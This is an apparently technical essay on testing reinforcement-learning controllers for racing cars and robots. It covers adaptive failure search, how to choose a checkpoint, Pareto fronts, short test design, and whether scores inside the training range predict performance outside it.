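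Awasthi and colleagues ran such searches on their motion planner, which had failed in two ways on the three-parameter grid. The car left the road in 56 simulations, and the planner found no solution at the start in 52. They ran each of four versions of the search ten times, starting with 15 tests from a Latin hypercube and stopping at 150 tests in total at most. The versions that balanced exploration against exploitation always found both types of failure, usually in fewer than 100 simulations. One greedy version missed one of the types in five of its ten searches, and the other did so in two of ten.

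The choice of score explains the worse of those two results. That version searched for large sideways movements of the car. When the planner found no solution, the car never moved, and the software recorded its starting position of 1.75 metres from the centreline, which counted as safe because the threshold for leaving the road was 3.5 metres. Scoring the planner's success or failure instead avoided this problem, but gave the model no guidance until the first failure was found.

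Awasthi and colleagues emphasise the saving compared with 1,331 grid simulations, but random search would have been a fairer comparison. Each failure type occupies about 4% of the grid, so random search would find both in about 37 simulations on average, and would fail to find both within 150 less than 1% of the time. The greedy searches therefore did worse than random search. They also stopped once they had found both types, which they could do only because the full grid had already shown that there were two. Someone testing a new controller wouldn't know how many failure types there were, and so wouldn't know when to stop.

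Adaptive search is more useful when tests are hard to run. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined many easy-to-run simulations with a few tests of the system they cared about. In one case, a four-legged robot with a learned controller had to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. The limit was 30 tests, ten of them random. About 60% of the tests exposed failures, compared with 50% for another adaptive method. The most severe failures appeared in 20% of the tests, compared with none for the other method. These are rough estimates because there were only two repetitions.

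Parashar and colleagues also show why a search needs steps that encourage variety. When they removed both of these steps in a vehicle-detection task, the search found more failures by returning to similar ones. The share of tests that exposed failures rose from 24% to 32%, but a measure of how widely those failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48.

The settings from an adaptive search are a poor basis for comparing controllers. Each controller gets different tests, concentrated where it does badly, so neither its average score nor its number of failures describes the whole range. For the car with five parameters, an experimenter could compare all controllers on the same few thousand Latin hypercube or Sobol points. The experimenter could then search separately for failures of each controller that the shared points missed, and make a finer two-parameter map around any found.

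## Which saved version of the controller should be tested?

A sweep over 441 cars takes about fifteen hours on one console, so experimenters usually run it on one checkpoint from each training run. The simplest choice is the last one, but it is a poor choice if the controller has deteriorated by then, as sometimes happens in reinforcement learning. When Usaratniwart and colleagues trained robots in a single setting by the ordinary method, the return in that setting stabilized, but the return in unseen settings later became unstable or stopped improving.

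It is less clear how much an experimenter gains by choosing a checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this for language models trained on worked examples. Across 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Yet in 60 runs on mathematics, picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 310 validation examples gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Picking by validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one. Reinforcement learning is usually less steady, so choosing may help more there, but any selection rule should still have to do better than keeping the last checkpoint.

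### The rule in the racing study

Grooten and colleagues scored the controller regularly during training on three preset settings inside the training range. They formed a Pareto front from these scores and picked one checkpoint per run from it. They don't say which three settings they used, how often they scored them, or whether the score was lap time, return or something else. They also don't say how they chose a single checkpoint from the front, which usually contains several. Their public repository doesn't provide these details for the racing results, because it excludes the Gran Turismo code. Its instructions include training commands and wind ranges but no selection rule.

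With RMA, the experimenter must also choose a checkpoint to freeze between its two phases. Grooten and colleagues call this step "brittle" and suggest it is one reason SPARC did better. If the frozen checkpoint is poor, the history adapter spends the whole second phase learning to imitate a poor encoder. The comparison between RMA and SPARC therefore depends partly on a selection procedure that other researchers can't reconstruct.

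### Dominance and the Pareto front

One checkpoint dominates another if it scores at least as well in every setting and better in at least one. With $s_i(x)$ for the score of checkpoint $x$ in setting $i$, $x$ dominates $y$ if

$$s_i(x) \ge s_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad s_i(x) > s_i(y) \text{ for some } i.$$

The Pareto front consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. Here are five invented checkpoints with scores in three settings, where higher is better:

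| Checkpoint | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Mean | Worst | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 84 | 70 | 83.3 | 70 | Yes |
| B | 85 | 82 | 78 | 81.7 | 78 | Yes |
| C | 90 | 80 | 69 | 79.7 | 69 | No, A dominates it |
| D | 70 | 95 | 60 | 75.0 | 60 | Yes |
| E | 84 | 81 | 77 | 80.7 | 77 | No, B dominates it |

Being on the front is only weak evidence that a version is a good choice. D has the lowest mean and the lowest worst score of the five, but it stays on the front because no other version reaches 95 in setting 2. E is not on the front, although most people would prefer it to D.

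A, B and D are all on the front, so the experimenter still needs a rule for choosing among them. A has the highest mean and B has the best worst case. Any of the three can have the highest weighted mean, depending on the weights. If the other two settings share the remaining weight equally, B scores higher than A when setting 3 has more than about 45% of the weight, and D scores highest when setting 2 has more than about 62%. The weights should reflect how often the controller will encounter each kind of condition.

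The checkpoint with the highest mean is always on the front, because any checkpoint that dominated it would have a higher mean. An experimenter who intends to use the mean therefore doesn't need to compute the front. The choice of checkpoint depends on the second step, which Grooten and colleagues leave out.

In this example, every checkpoint scores lowest in setting 3, so choosing by the worst case means choosing by setting 3 alone. That makes sense if low scores there mean real danger, but less so if the car in that setting is simply too slow for anyone to score well. Dividing each score by a reference driver's score in the same car, as the racing study does for its final results, reduces this problem.

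### Why fronts get crowded

The more scores each checkpoint has, the easier it is for a checkpoint to be unbeaten on some combination of them. The expected size of the front is easy to calculate if the scores are independent and have no ties.

Take 100 checkpoints with two scores each, and sort them from best to worst on the first score. The checkpoint in position $i$ is on the front only if its second score is the highest among the first $i$, which has a probability of $1/i$. The expected number on the front is

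$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 5.2.$$

With three scores, sort on the first again. The checkpoint in position $i$ now has to be on the two-score front of the first $i$ checkpoints. That front has $H_i = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1i$ members on average, so the probability is $H_i/i$, and the expected total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \frac{H_i}{i} \approx 14.3.$$

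*Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) gives a general relation between the front for one number of scores and the front for one more. Applying it repeatedly gives about 28 survivors with four scores and 59 with six. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) shows that if the number of scores grows fast enough with the number of points, the chance that any given point is on the front approaches 1.

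Real scores are usually related, because a checkpoint that steers well tends to do well in every car. This makes the front smaller, and if all three settings ranked the checkpoints identically, only one would be on it. But late in a run, many checkpoints may be almost equally good, and the differences between their scores are then mostly luck. Luck in one setting is unrelated to luck in another, so about 14 out of 100 such checkpoints will be on the front even though they are no better than the rest.

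### Other ways to choose

One way to compromise between the mean and the worst case is to shortlist checkpoints by one and choose among them by the other. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) takes a similar approach for classifiers, keeping every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best, then ranking those by how reliable their stated confidence is. It uses no data from the new conditions. In the example above, a tolerance of two points on the mean keeps A and B, and B is then chosen for its better worst case. B's mean is 1.7 points lower than A's, but it scores eight points higher in the hardest setting.

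*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint without separate runs, using results on the hardest few per cent of the training samples from the steps just before it. For a racing controller, one could average the returns from the most difficult cars over the last few thousand training episodes before each checkpoint. This takes almost no extra computation, but the controller changes during those episodes, so the average partly reflects earlier versions.

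When methods are being compared, the same rule should be used to choose a checkpoint for each one. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of language-model agents that work in a computer terminal, picks the checkpoint with the highest validation success for its own method and every rival, so a rival that deteriorates late in training is still represented by its best version. The study analyses the full training curves separately, which is sensible because picking the best checkpoint hides instability. Someone training a controller without a good validation set would also want to know how the last checkpoint performs.

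### Why the winner looks too good

As with tuning, the highest of many measured scores is high partly by luck. If 100 checkpoints all have a true average return of 400 and each measured average has a standard error of 20, the highest measurement will be about 450, or 2.5 standard errors too high. This excess grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from about 1.5 standard errors for ten to 3.2 for a thousand.

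Selection is more useful when the checkpoints differ in their true averages, but the winning score is still too high. If the true averages also vary with a standard deviation of 20, the best measurement will be about 471 and the true average of that checkpoint about 435. The experimenter gains about 35 points by choosing it, but would estimate a gain of about 70 from the score.

The remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes across the whole grid, including the settings used for selection. Running more episodes per checkpoint also helps, since four times as many halve the standard error. An experimenter with limited console time can score every checkpoint on a few episodes, rerun the best five on more, choose one of those by its new score, and then run the sweep.

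Chang and colleagues describe a way to measure the excess from existing scores. They randomly split the evaluation items into two halves, choose a checkpoint using the first half, and measure its lead over the last checkpoint on both halves. The difference between the two leads estimates how much the selection inflates the chosen checkpoint's lead. They average this difference over 200 random splits, using each half in turn to choose the checkpoint. For the car, splitting the laps within each setting would measure only the effect of luck. Splitting the settings would also show whether the chosen checkpoint suits the particular cars used to choose it.

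### When test cells become validation data

The 320 cells outside the training range are a fair test only if nobody uses them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally good, and each randomly fails to finish 1% of its laps in those cells. With one lap per cell, a typical checkpoint has about three unfinished laps. But each has about a 4% chance of finishing all 320, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 100 does. An unfinished lap counts as a ratio of 2.0, so that checkpoint's average looks about 0.01 better than it should, which is about the size of SPARC's published lead over RMA in these cells.

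Grooten and colleagues report choosing their checkpoints on settings inside the range, which avoids this problem. The calculation shows that a little leakage would be enough to produce a difference of that size. Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways than picking the checkpoint with the highest outside score. An experimenter might look at the heat maps of two checkpoints from the front before choosing between them, or repeat a training run because its map looked bad. After that, the cells are validation data, and an unbiased test needs settings that nobody has looked at, such as more extreme cars or another track.

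Choosing a checkpoint only by its performance inside the training range assumes that checkpoints that do well there also do well outside it. An experimenter who doubts this can instead choose by performance on a validation band just outside the range.

Selection can also cause an improvement that a study attributes to something else. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of the reward-shaping method GERS don't separate the effect of the shaped reward from that of choosing the best of many controllers. Each round of the search starts from the previous round's best-scoring controller, so the benefits of selection could build up. The search deliberately doesn't return to the best controller of all earlier rounds, because that controller may have scored well by luck.

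A full-length search also uses about 490 million training steps. The ordinary controller in the comparison was trained for 30 million steps and was not selected using the validation settings.

Repeating the search with a fixed reward, as they propose, would need as much computing as the original search. A partial check that needs less computing would be to save 60 checkpoints from ordinary training and choose among them on the same validation settings. If that closed much of the gap between ordinary training and GERS, less of the gap could be attributed to the shaped reward.

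### Choosing the test settings with a game

Scoring every checkpoint on all 121 cells inside the training range would be thorough but slow, and three cells chosen by hand may be a poor substitute. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) introduces RPOSST ("robust population optimization for a small set of test cases"), a method for finding a short test to use in place of a long one.

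The method starts with a modest collection of existing controllers, the tuning set, and runs each of them on every test case. This produces a table in which $A_{ij}$ is the result of controller $j$ on test case $i$. The full test score of a controller is a weighted average of its column, with weights $\sigma_i$. A short test uses only a small group $\tau$ of $m$ cases, with weights $\hat\sigma_i$ of its own. Its error for controller $j$ is

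$$\Bigl|\sum_{i \in \tau} \hat\sigma_i A_{ij} - \sum_i \sigma_i A_{ij}\Bigr|.$$

Two things are uncertain when the designer builds the test: what future controllers will be like, and which conditions people will then care about most. RPOSST handles both by treating the problem as a game between a test chooser and an adversary. Each round goes as follows:

1. The chooser selects $m$ test cases and their weights.
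2. The software draws $N$ random pairs, each consisting of a controller from the tuning set and a possible set of weights for the full test.
3. The adversary keeps the $k$ pairs for which the short test has the largest errors.
4. The chooser's loss is the average error over those $k$ pairs, and it adjusts its weights to reduce the loss in later rounds.

This minimises the average error when $k$ equals $N$, and comes close to minimising the largest error when $k$ is much smaller than $N$. Morrill and colleagues used a version that averages over the worst 1% of cases and needs no random draws.

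The five checkpoints from before show why the difference matters. Let the full test be the plain mean of the three settings, and suppose that there is time for only one setting:

| Short test | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 6.9 | 12.7 (checkpoint A) |
| Setting 2 | 4.3 | 20.0 (checkpoint D) |
| Setting 3 | 9.3 | 15.0 (checkpoint D) |

Setting 2 has the smallest average error, and its score is within one point of the true mean for four of the five checkpoints. But its score for D is 95 instead of 75, which would make the worst checkpoint look like the best. An adversary would always pick D, so the chooser would have to move to setting 1.

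Morrill and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the test from this 1% version is nearly as good as the best possible test with $m$ cases. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{m/T}$. If no test with $m$ cases is accurate, this one won't be either. The guarantee extends to future controllers only if their results are weighted averages of results in the table. Errors average in the same way, so a mixture of A to E could never have an error above 12.7 on setting 1. The guarantee doesn't cover a controller that fails in an entirely new way, so Morrill and colleagues recommend a varied tuning set and suggest using both skilled and unskilled checkpoints from earlier training runs.

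A small error in the score also doesn't guarantee the right choice. Among equally weighted pairs of settings in the example, settings 2 and 3 have the smallest maximum error, at 6.3 points. That pair gives B a score of 80 and A a score of 77, even though A has the higher mean on the full test. When the leading candidates are this close, the short test can produce a shortlist, but choosing among them requires the full test.

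Morrill and colleagues tried the method on a toy passing game, two poker competitions and one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7. In the races, the test cases were opponents rather than physical settings. The pool contained 43 trained controllers and three of the game's built-in drivers, and all 46 served as both candidates and opponents. In each of 100 repetitions, they hid the results of a random 20% of candidates, built a two-opponent test from the rest, and measured its error on the hidden candidates.

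RPOSST chose the same two opponents in 90% of the repetitions. One of them wins about half its races, so it separates good candidates from mediocre ones. The other is weaker, but the worst candidates still lose to it, and the strongest almost always beat it. The three strongest drivers against these two opponents are also the three strongest against all 46. One of the three is a built-in driver with an overpowered car. In most repetitions, RPOSST had used any given driver's results to build the test, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the errors on hidden candidates. On those candidates, RPOSST did about as well as or better than every simpler method in each domain. Its advantage largely disappeared in a version of the races that penalised collisions, where all methods had larger errors.

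The same approach could select cells to replace SPARC's three unexplained settings. The test cases would be the 121 cells inside the training range, and the tuning set might be 20 checkpoints from earlier runs. Running each checkpoint for one lap in each cell would take 2,420 laps, or about 80 hours on one console at two minutes per lap. Scoring 100 new checkpoints on three cells would then take ten hours, compared with about 400 hours for all 121 cells. Two of the SPARC researchers also worked on RPOSST. The SPARC study cites it when discussing the difficulty of choosing a checkpoint, but doesn't say whether it influenced the choice of the three settings.

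### Ranking checkpoints without running them

On a physical robot, even three trials per checkpoint can be too many. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks checkpoints using only recordings of successful attempts. Its controllers move objects with robot arms and learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than from reward.

The usual shortcut is to run each checkpoint on the recorded observations and measure how far its actions differ from the recorded ones. Kim and colleagues point out that this measure counts many small deviations that do no harm, because the robot corrects them at the next step. They also note that a single large deviation can ruin the attempt, yet the comparison continues through recorded situations that the robot would never have reached.

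RACE therefore scores each recorded moment by finding similar moments in the successful recordings and measuring how much the actions there vary. A deviation within that variation scores 1, and a larger one scores lower. The method then multiplies the scores step by step and averages the running product over the recording. For example, if a checkpoint scores 1 at four of five steps and 0.2 at the other, a plain average is 0.84 wherever the mistake occurs. The running product averages 0.84 if the mistake comes at the last step but 0.52 if it comes at the third, because the low score also lowers the product at every later step.

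Kim and colleagues tested this on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and twelve checkpoints per run. They established each checkpoint's true success rate with 200 simulated attempts and ranked the checkpoints from ten recorded demonstrations that the controller had not trained on:

| Measure | RACE | Validation loss | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with true success | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0 |
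| Best checkpoint ranked first | 44% | 31% | 8% |
| Best checkpoint in the top three | 75% | 59% | 25% |
| Best checkpoint in the top five | 95% | 75% | 42% |

Validation loss ranked the checkpoints well on six of the eight tasks, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.97, but on the other two its ranking was closer to the reverse of the true one. Its correlation of 0.97 came from one of the six, clearing up a drawer, where RACE reached only 0.64. RACE's lowest correlation on any task was 0.59. RACE was also much less sensitive to the source of the recordings. When these came from another trained controller instead of human demonstrations, its average correlation was 0.79, while that of validation loss fell to −0.10.

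In another test, Kim and colleagues disturbed one controller in two ways that changed its average prediction error by the same amount. Slight noise throughout the task lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%. Stronger noise only at the critical moment, when the robot aligns a lid with a box, lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 53%. They also ran 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, with two types of controller and three tasks for each. The RACE ranking agreed with actual success better than the alternatives.

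These results use settings tuned to each task. When all tasks shared the same settings, the average correlation across tasks and recording sources fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Tuning for a new task might require some of the robot trials the method is meant to avoid. RACE also produces only a ranking, not a success rate, so Kim and colleagues recommend it for shortlisting checkpoints and still test the chosen ones on the robot.

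This method is less suited to a racing controller trained on reward. Such a controller may find a faster line through a bend than the recorded one, and RACE would count that as a deviation. Simulator laps take only two minutes and damage nothing, so it is better to run the checkpoints in the simulator. The method would be more useful for a controller that imitates human drivers and must be tested in a real car.

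## Do scores inside the training range predict scores outside it?

Grooten and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its scores in three settings inside the training range, though they were mainly interested in performance outside it. They give no scores for the checkpoints they rejected, so readers can't check whether the best checkpoints inside the range also tend to be the best outside it. Their experiment on car models does show whether the five training methods keep the same order on unfamiliar cars.

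### Trained and untrained cars on three tracks

The experimenters compared scores on the roughly 400 training cars with scores on about 100 unusual held-out cars on three tracks: Grand Valley (5.1 km of tarmac), the Nürburgring (25.4 km) and Catalunya Rallycross (1.1 km of dirt and tarmac). Every training episode used a random car with one of nine types of tyre. The scores are again lap-time ratios averaged over three runs, with an unfinished lap counted as 2.0.

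| Track | Method | Ratio, trained cars | Ratio, untrained cars | Laps completed, trained | Laps completed, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | Observation only | 0.9929 | 1.0641 | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| | History input | 0.9904 | 1.0826 | 99.7% | 92.6% |
| | RMA | 1.0046 | 1.0560 | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| | SPARC | 0.9999 | 1.0491 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| | Oracle | 0.9884 | 1.1348 | 100.0% | 90.9% |
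| Nürburgring | Observation only | 1.0202 | 1.1745 | 95.9% | 81.9% |
| | History input | 0.9984 | 1.1204 | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| | RMA | 1.1085 | 1.2995 | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| | SPARC | 1.0254 | 1.1199 | 95.9% | 89.0% |
| | Oracle | 0.9804 | 1.1182 | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Catalunya | Observation only | 0.9319 | 0.9560 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | History input | 0.9294 | 0.9553 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| | RMA | 0.9445 | 0.9667 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
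| | SPARC | 0.9432 | 0.9631 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Oracle | 0.9282 | 1.1354 | 100.0% | 85.3% |

On cars used in training, the controllers rank in the same order on every track: oracle, history input, observation only, SPARC, RMA. On cars not used in training, the oracle drops from first to last at Grand Valley and Catalunya. It stays first at the Nürburgring, but its lead over SPARC there is only 0.0017, and its standard error is 0.0215.

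Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two orders as one number. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ methods and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. For Grand Valley, with 1 as the fastest:

| Method | Rank, trained cars | Rank, untrained cars | $d$ | $d^2$ |
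|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| History input | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Observation only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SPARC | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| RMA | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 38, so $\rho = 1 - 228/120 = -0.9$. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the Nürburgring and 0.0 for Catalunya. In the power-and-mass experiment, the correlation is also about 0.7.

Five methods are very few for calculating a correlation. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would occur 8% of the time, and one of at least 0.7 would occur 23% of the time. Removing a single method can also change the result greatly. Without the oracle, the correlation at Catalunya rises from 0.0 to 1.0, because the other four methods are in the same order in both rankings. At Grand Valley it only changes from −0.9 to −0.8.

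Rank correlation also treats a swap between two nearly equal methods like a swap between two very different ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares simulated and real robot tests, therefore adds a measure that weights each wrongly ordered pair by the difference in real performance. Regret is simpler for someone who only wants to choose the best method. It is the best available score minus the chosen method's score, or the reverse for lap times. Among the four methods that don't need the context at test time, history input is fastest on trained cars on every track. Choosing it would give a regret on untrained cars of 0.034 at Grand Valley, 0.0005 at the Nürburgring and zero at Catalunya.

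Most of the reversal among these four at Grand Valley comes from unfinished laps. Without the 2.0 penalties, the average ratios are about 1.009 for history input, 1.016 for observation only, 1.028 for RMA and 1.030 for SPARC, which is nearly the order on trained cars. This comparison favours methods that fail with the hardest cars, because those cars drop out of their averages. Even so, the four methods' speed on trained cars predicted their speed on untrained cars fairly well, but not how often they would finish. Their completion rates on trained cars couldn't have predicted that either, because all were above 99%.

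These figures compare methods, and checkpoints of one run may behave differently. If unfamiliar context values cause the oracle's failures, all its checkpoints would share that weakness. One comparison in the study is a little closer to a choice between checkpoints. Grooten and colleagues also trained a variant of SPARC in which the expert network, which receives the true context, controls the car during training. At the Nürburgring, this variant did better than standard SPARC on trained cars (1.011 against 1.025) but worse on untrained ones (1.153 against 1.120). Someone choosing between them by their results on trained cars would have picked the one that did worse on untrained cars, although the difference on trained cars is smaller than its standard error.

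### Where the two scores rise together

The best evidence for choosing a controller by its scores in familiar conditions comes from image classification. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many classifiers on data like their training data and on data that differed from it, using images that included everyday photographs, satellite images and camera-trap pictures of wildlife. Classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new data, and the relationship was strong enough to predict one accuracy from the other. It held across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Training length matters most here because checkpoints from one run differ in how long they have trained.

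Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations, for instance with some artificial image distortions and with tissue samples in the Camelyon17 dataset. Later researchers found cases where the relationship reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that the best performance on new data sometimes requires giving up some accuracy on familiar data. In those cases, selecting models by their accuracy on familiar data excludes the ones that do best on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can reverse when the training data is noisy and has many features that are irrelevant to the task. A model can use irrelevant features to fit the noise, which does little harm until those features change.

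Results for classifiers may not carry over to controllers. A classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next, but a car that brakes too late enters the bend too fast, which may put it in a situation that did not occur in training.

In a small robot experiment, *When Absolute State Fails* (2026), three versions of a controller ranked in the same order in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The versions differed in how they represented the robot's position. They averaged 3.30, 2.25 and 0.75 in familiar conditions, and 2.94, 2.56 and 0 in unfamiliar ones. The zero marks a test that the experimenters stopped because the robot was moving dangerously.

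### Equal scores inside, different scores outside

Even a strong correlation across many models is little help in choosing between candidates with nearly the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this situation is common. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Changing only the random seed can be enough to produce these differences. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same effect in reinforcement learning.

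Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, used the CartPole balancing task to show that high scores inside the training range do not guarantee high scores outside it. They trained 16 controllers that differed only in their seeds, and all earned high rewards on the training platform, which extended 2.4 units either side of zero. The test put the cart at the centre of a much longer platform in a different place, so the controllers received position readings far outside those in training. Across 20,000 test cases, five of the 16 controllers still earned high rewards.

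Amir and colleagues also found a way to pick good controllers without test scores. They reasoned that networks trained independently are likely to agree on an unfamiliar input only if they are all right, since there are many ways to be wrong. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each pair of controllers, a verification program finds the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the new range of inputs.
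2. Each controller's disagreement score is the average of these differences over all its pairs.
3. The procedure removes the quarter of controllers with the highest scores and repeats the calculation with the rest.

The three controllers that remained after seven rounds were all among the five good ones. Three chosen at random would all be good less than 2% of the time. The method would fail if most of the controllers shared the same mistake, which is more likely with checkpoints of one run than with separate runs.

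Large robot models that score similarly on the original tasks can also differ widely when conditions change. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, first on the original tasks and then with one aspect changed at a time. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA succeeded on 97.1% and 95.2% of the original tasks, but on 59.7% and 4.3% when the main camera was moved. π₀-fast did best with the camera moved, at 66.4%, although it ranked eighth on the original tasks.

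Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between success rates in the original and changed conditions is 0.87 for lighting, 0.59 for camera position and 0.49 for the robot's starting pose. Scores in familiar conditions can therefore predict performance much better for some kinds of change than for others. Fei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to hardware. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a camera on the robot's wrist did almost as well on the original tasks (95.3%) as the version with one, but its success rate fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved.

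### Checkpoints late in a run

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, come closest to testing the selection rule. They trained a walking controller for a humanoid robot in simulation and took 13 checkpoints after the reward had levelled off but was still fluctuating. They ranked the checkpoints by how well the real robot stepped on the spot with each one. The training reward had a negative rank correlation with this order, and scores from a second simulator, set up to match the real test, had a correlation below 0.25.

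As an alternative, Khor and Weng calculated the lowest average reward each checkpoint could get if the robot's real movements differed from the simulated ones by a limited amount. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.55. However, that was the result for the best of several limits, which they could identify only by using the real results. Two unrelated rankings of 13 checkpoints would also have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 5% of the time.

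In a second test, the robot walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator's ranking of five checkpoints matched the real-world ranking perfectly when the score included nearly all of the training reward. When the score included only how upright and steady the torso was, the correlation was −0.3. Only the score differed between the two cases, so how well a simulated score predicts a real one also depends on what the score measures.

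Correlations can look much better when the checkpoints span a whole training run. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkpoints of a robot controller, saved between 20,000 and 100,000 training steps. Ranking them by error on recorded demonstrations gave the same order as ranking them by success rate. But for controllers trained on different amounts of data, ranking by ordinary prediction error gave almost the reverse of the success-rate order.

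An invented example shows how poor early checkpoints can hide a reversal among the good ones:

| Checkpoint | Rank inside the range | Rank outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Late 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Late 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Early 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Early 3 | 6 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.77 across all six checkpoints but −1 among the three late ones. Only the second number is relevant to choosing a checkpoint, because an experimenter doesn't need a careful rule to reject the early ones.

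Differences between late checkpoints may be too small to measure. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a study of a compressed robot controller, one checkpoint scored highest on the layouts used for selection, with 24 successes in 36 attempts. On new layouts it succeeded 18 times, while the checkpoints before and after it succeeded 20 and 21 times. These differences are within the variation between repeated tests. The experimenters had committed to their choice beforehand and reported its 18 successes on the new layouts.

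### What domain generalisation found about selection

Researchers in domain generalisation train a model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and test it on a source it has never seen. They also have to choose a model without using the test conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for this choice. It compares nine methods on seven collections of datasets under three rules: validate on held-out data from the training sources, leave out one training source at a time and validate on that, or validate on the test source itself. With careful tuning, ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best specialised methods.

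The third rule uses information that a designer wouldn't have in practice, and it can make a method look much better than it is. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the specialised methods' gains on a set of coloured digits disappeared when the test source wasn't used for selection. The clinical study compares validation on the training hospitals with validation on a separate environment. In some of its experiments, the strength of misleading patterns in the data varied between environments, and the validation environment's level was between those of the training and test environments. A band of settings just outside the car's training range would serve the same purpose as that validation environment.

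Recent robot studies also suggest that validation conditions should resemble the expected change. Huang and colleagues used validation recordings from outside the training conditions, with the same kind of change as in the test. When objects appeared in new positions, the controller with the lowest prediction error was also the most successful. With new backgrounds, the controller with the lowest prediction error had a success rate 12.5 percentage points below that of the most successful one. The gap was 1.4 points when they chose by their own measure, which counts only the critical moments of a task. For tasks absent from training, the gap was 12 points with either measure.

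Recordings from an unsuitable source can even reverse a ranking. When Kim and colleagues calculated validation loss on recordings of another controller with added noise, the correlation between that loss and true success fell to −0.47.

A designer who can't simulate the expected change may be able to test with a general disturbance instead. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some controllers learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but was unreliable on the real robot. The researchers trained controllers with several seeds, tested them in simulation with random noise added to their commands, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

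### Measuring the correlation before relying on it

*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that keeping the last controller, or choosing by training data, can miss the best one by a wide margin when training is unstable. It recommends selection on separate validation tests. For the car, the experimenter would also need to know whether validation inside the training range is enough, and can measure this as follows:

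1. Reserve the validation band between the training range and 65–135%, which contains 104 cells and leaves 216 for the final test.
2. Take about 20 checkpoints from the later part of each run, where the choice is difficult.
3. Score each checkpoint on 30 cells inside the training range and 30 in the outer band. At two minutes per lap, this takes about 40 hours per run on one console, or two hours on twenty.
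4. Calculate the rank correlation within each run, and the regret from choosing by the inside score. Pooling the runs would mix differences between seeds with differences between checkpoints.

A low correlation can also result from too few laps. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the variation in the two scores that reflect real differences between checkpoints, the measured correlation is roughly

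$$\rho_{\text{measured}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_1 q_2}.$$

If luck accounts for half the variation in each score, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.5. Repeating the laps from new starting positions shows how much of the variation is luck. With twenty checkpoints, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the range is wider if neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical.

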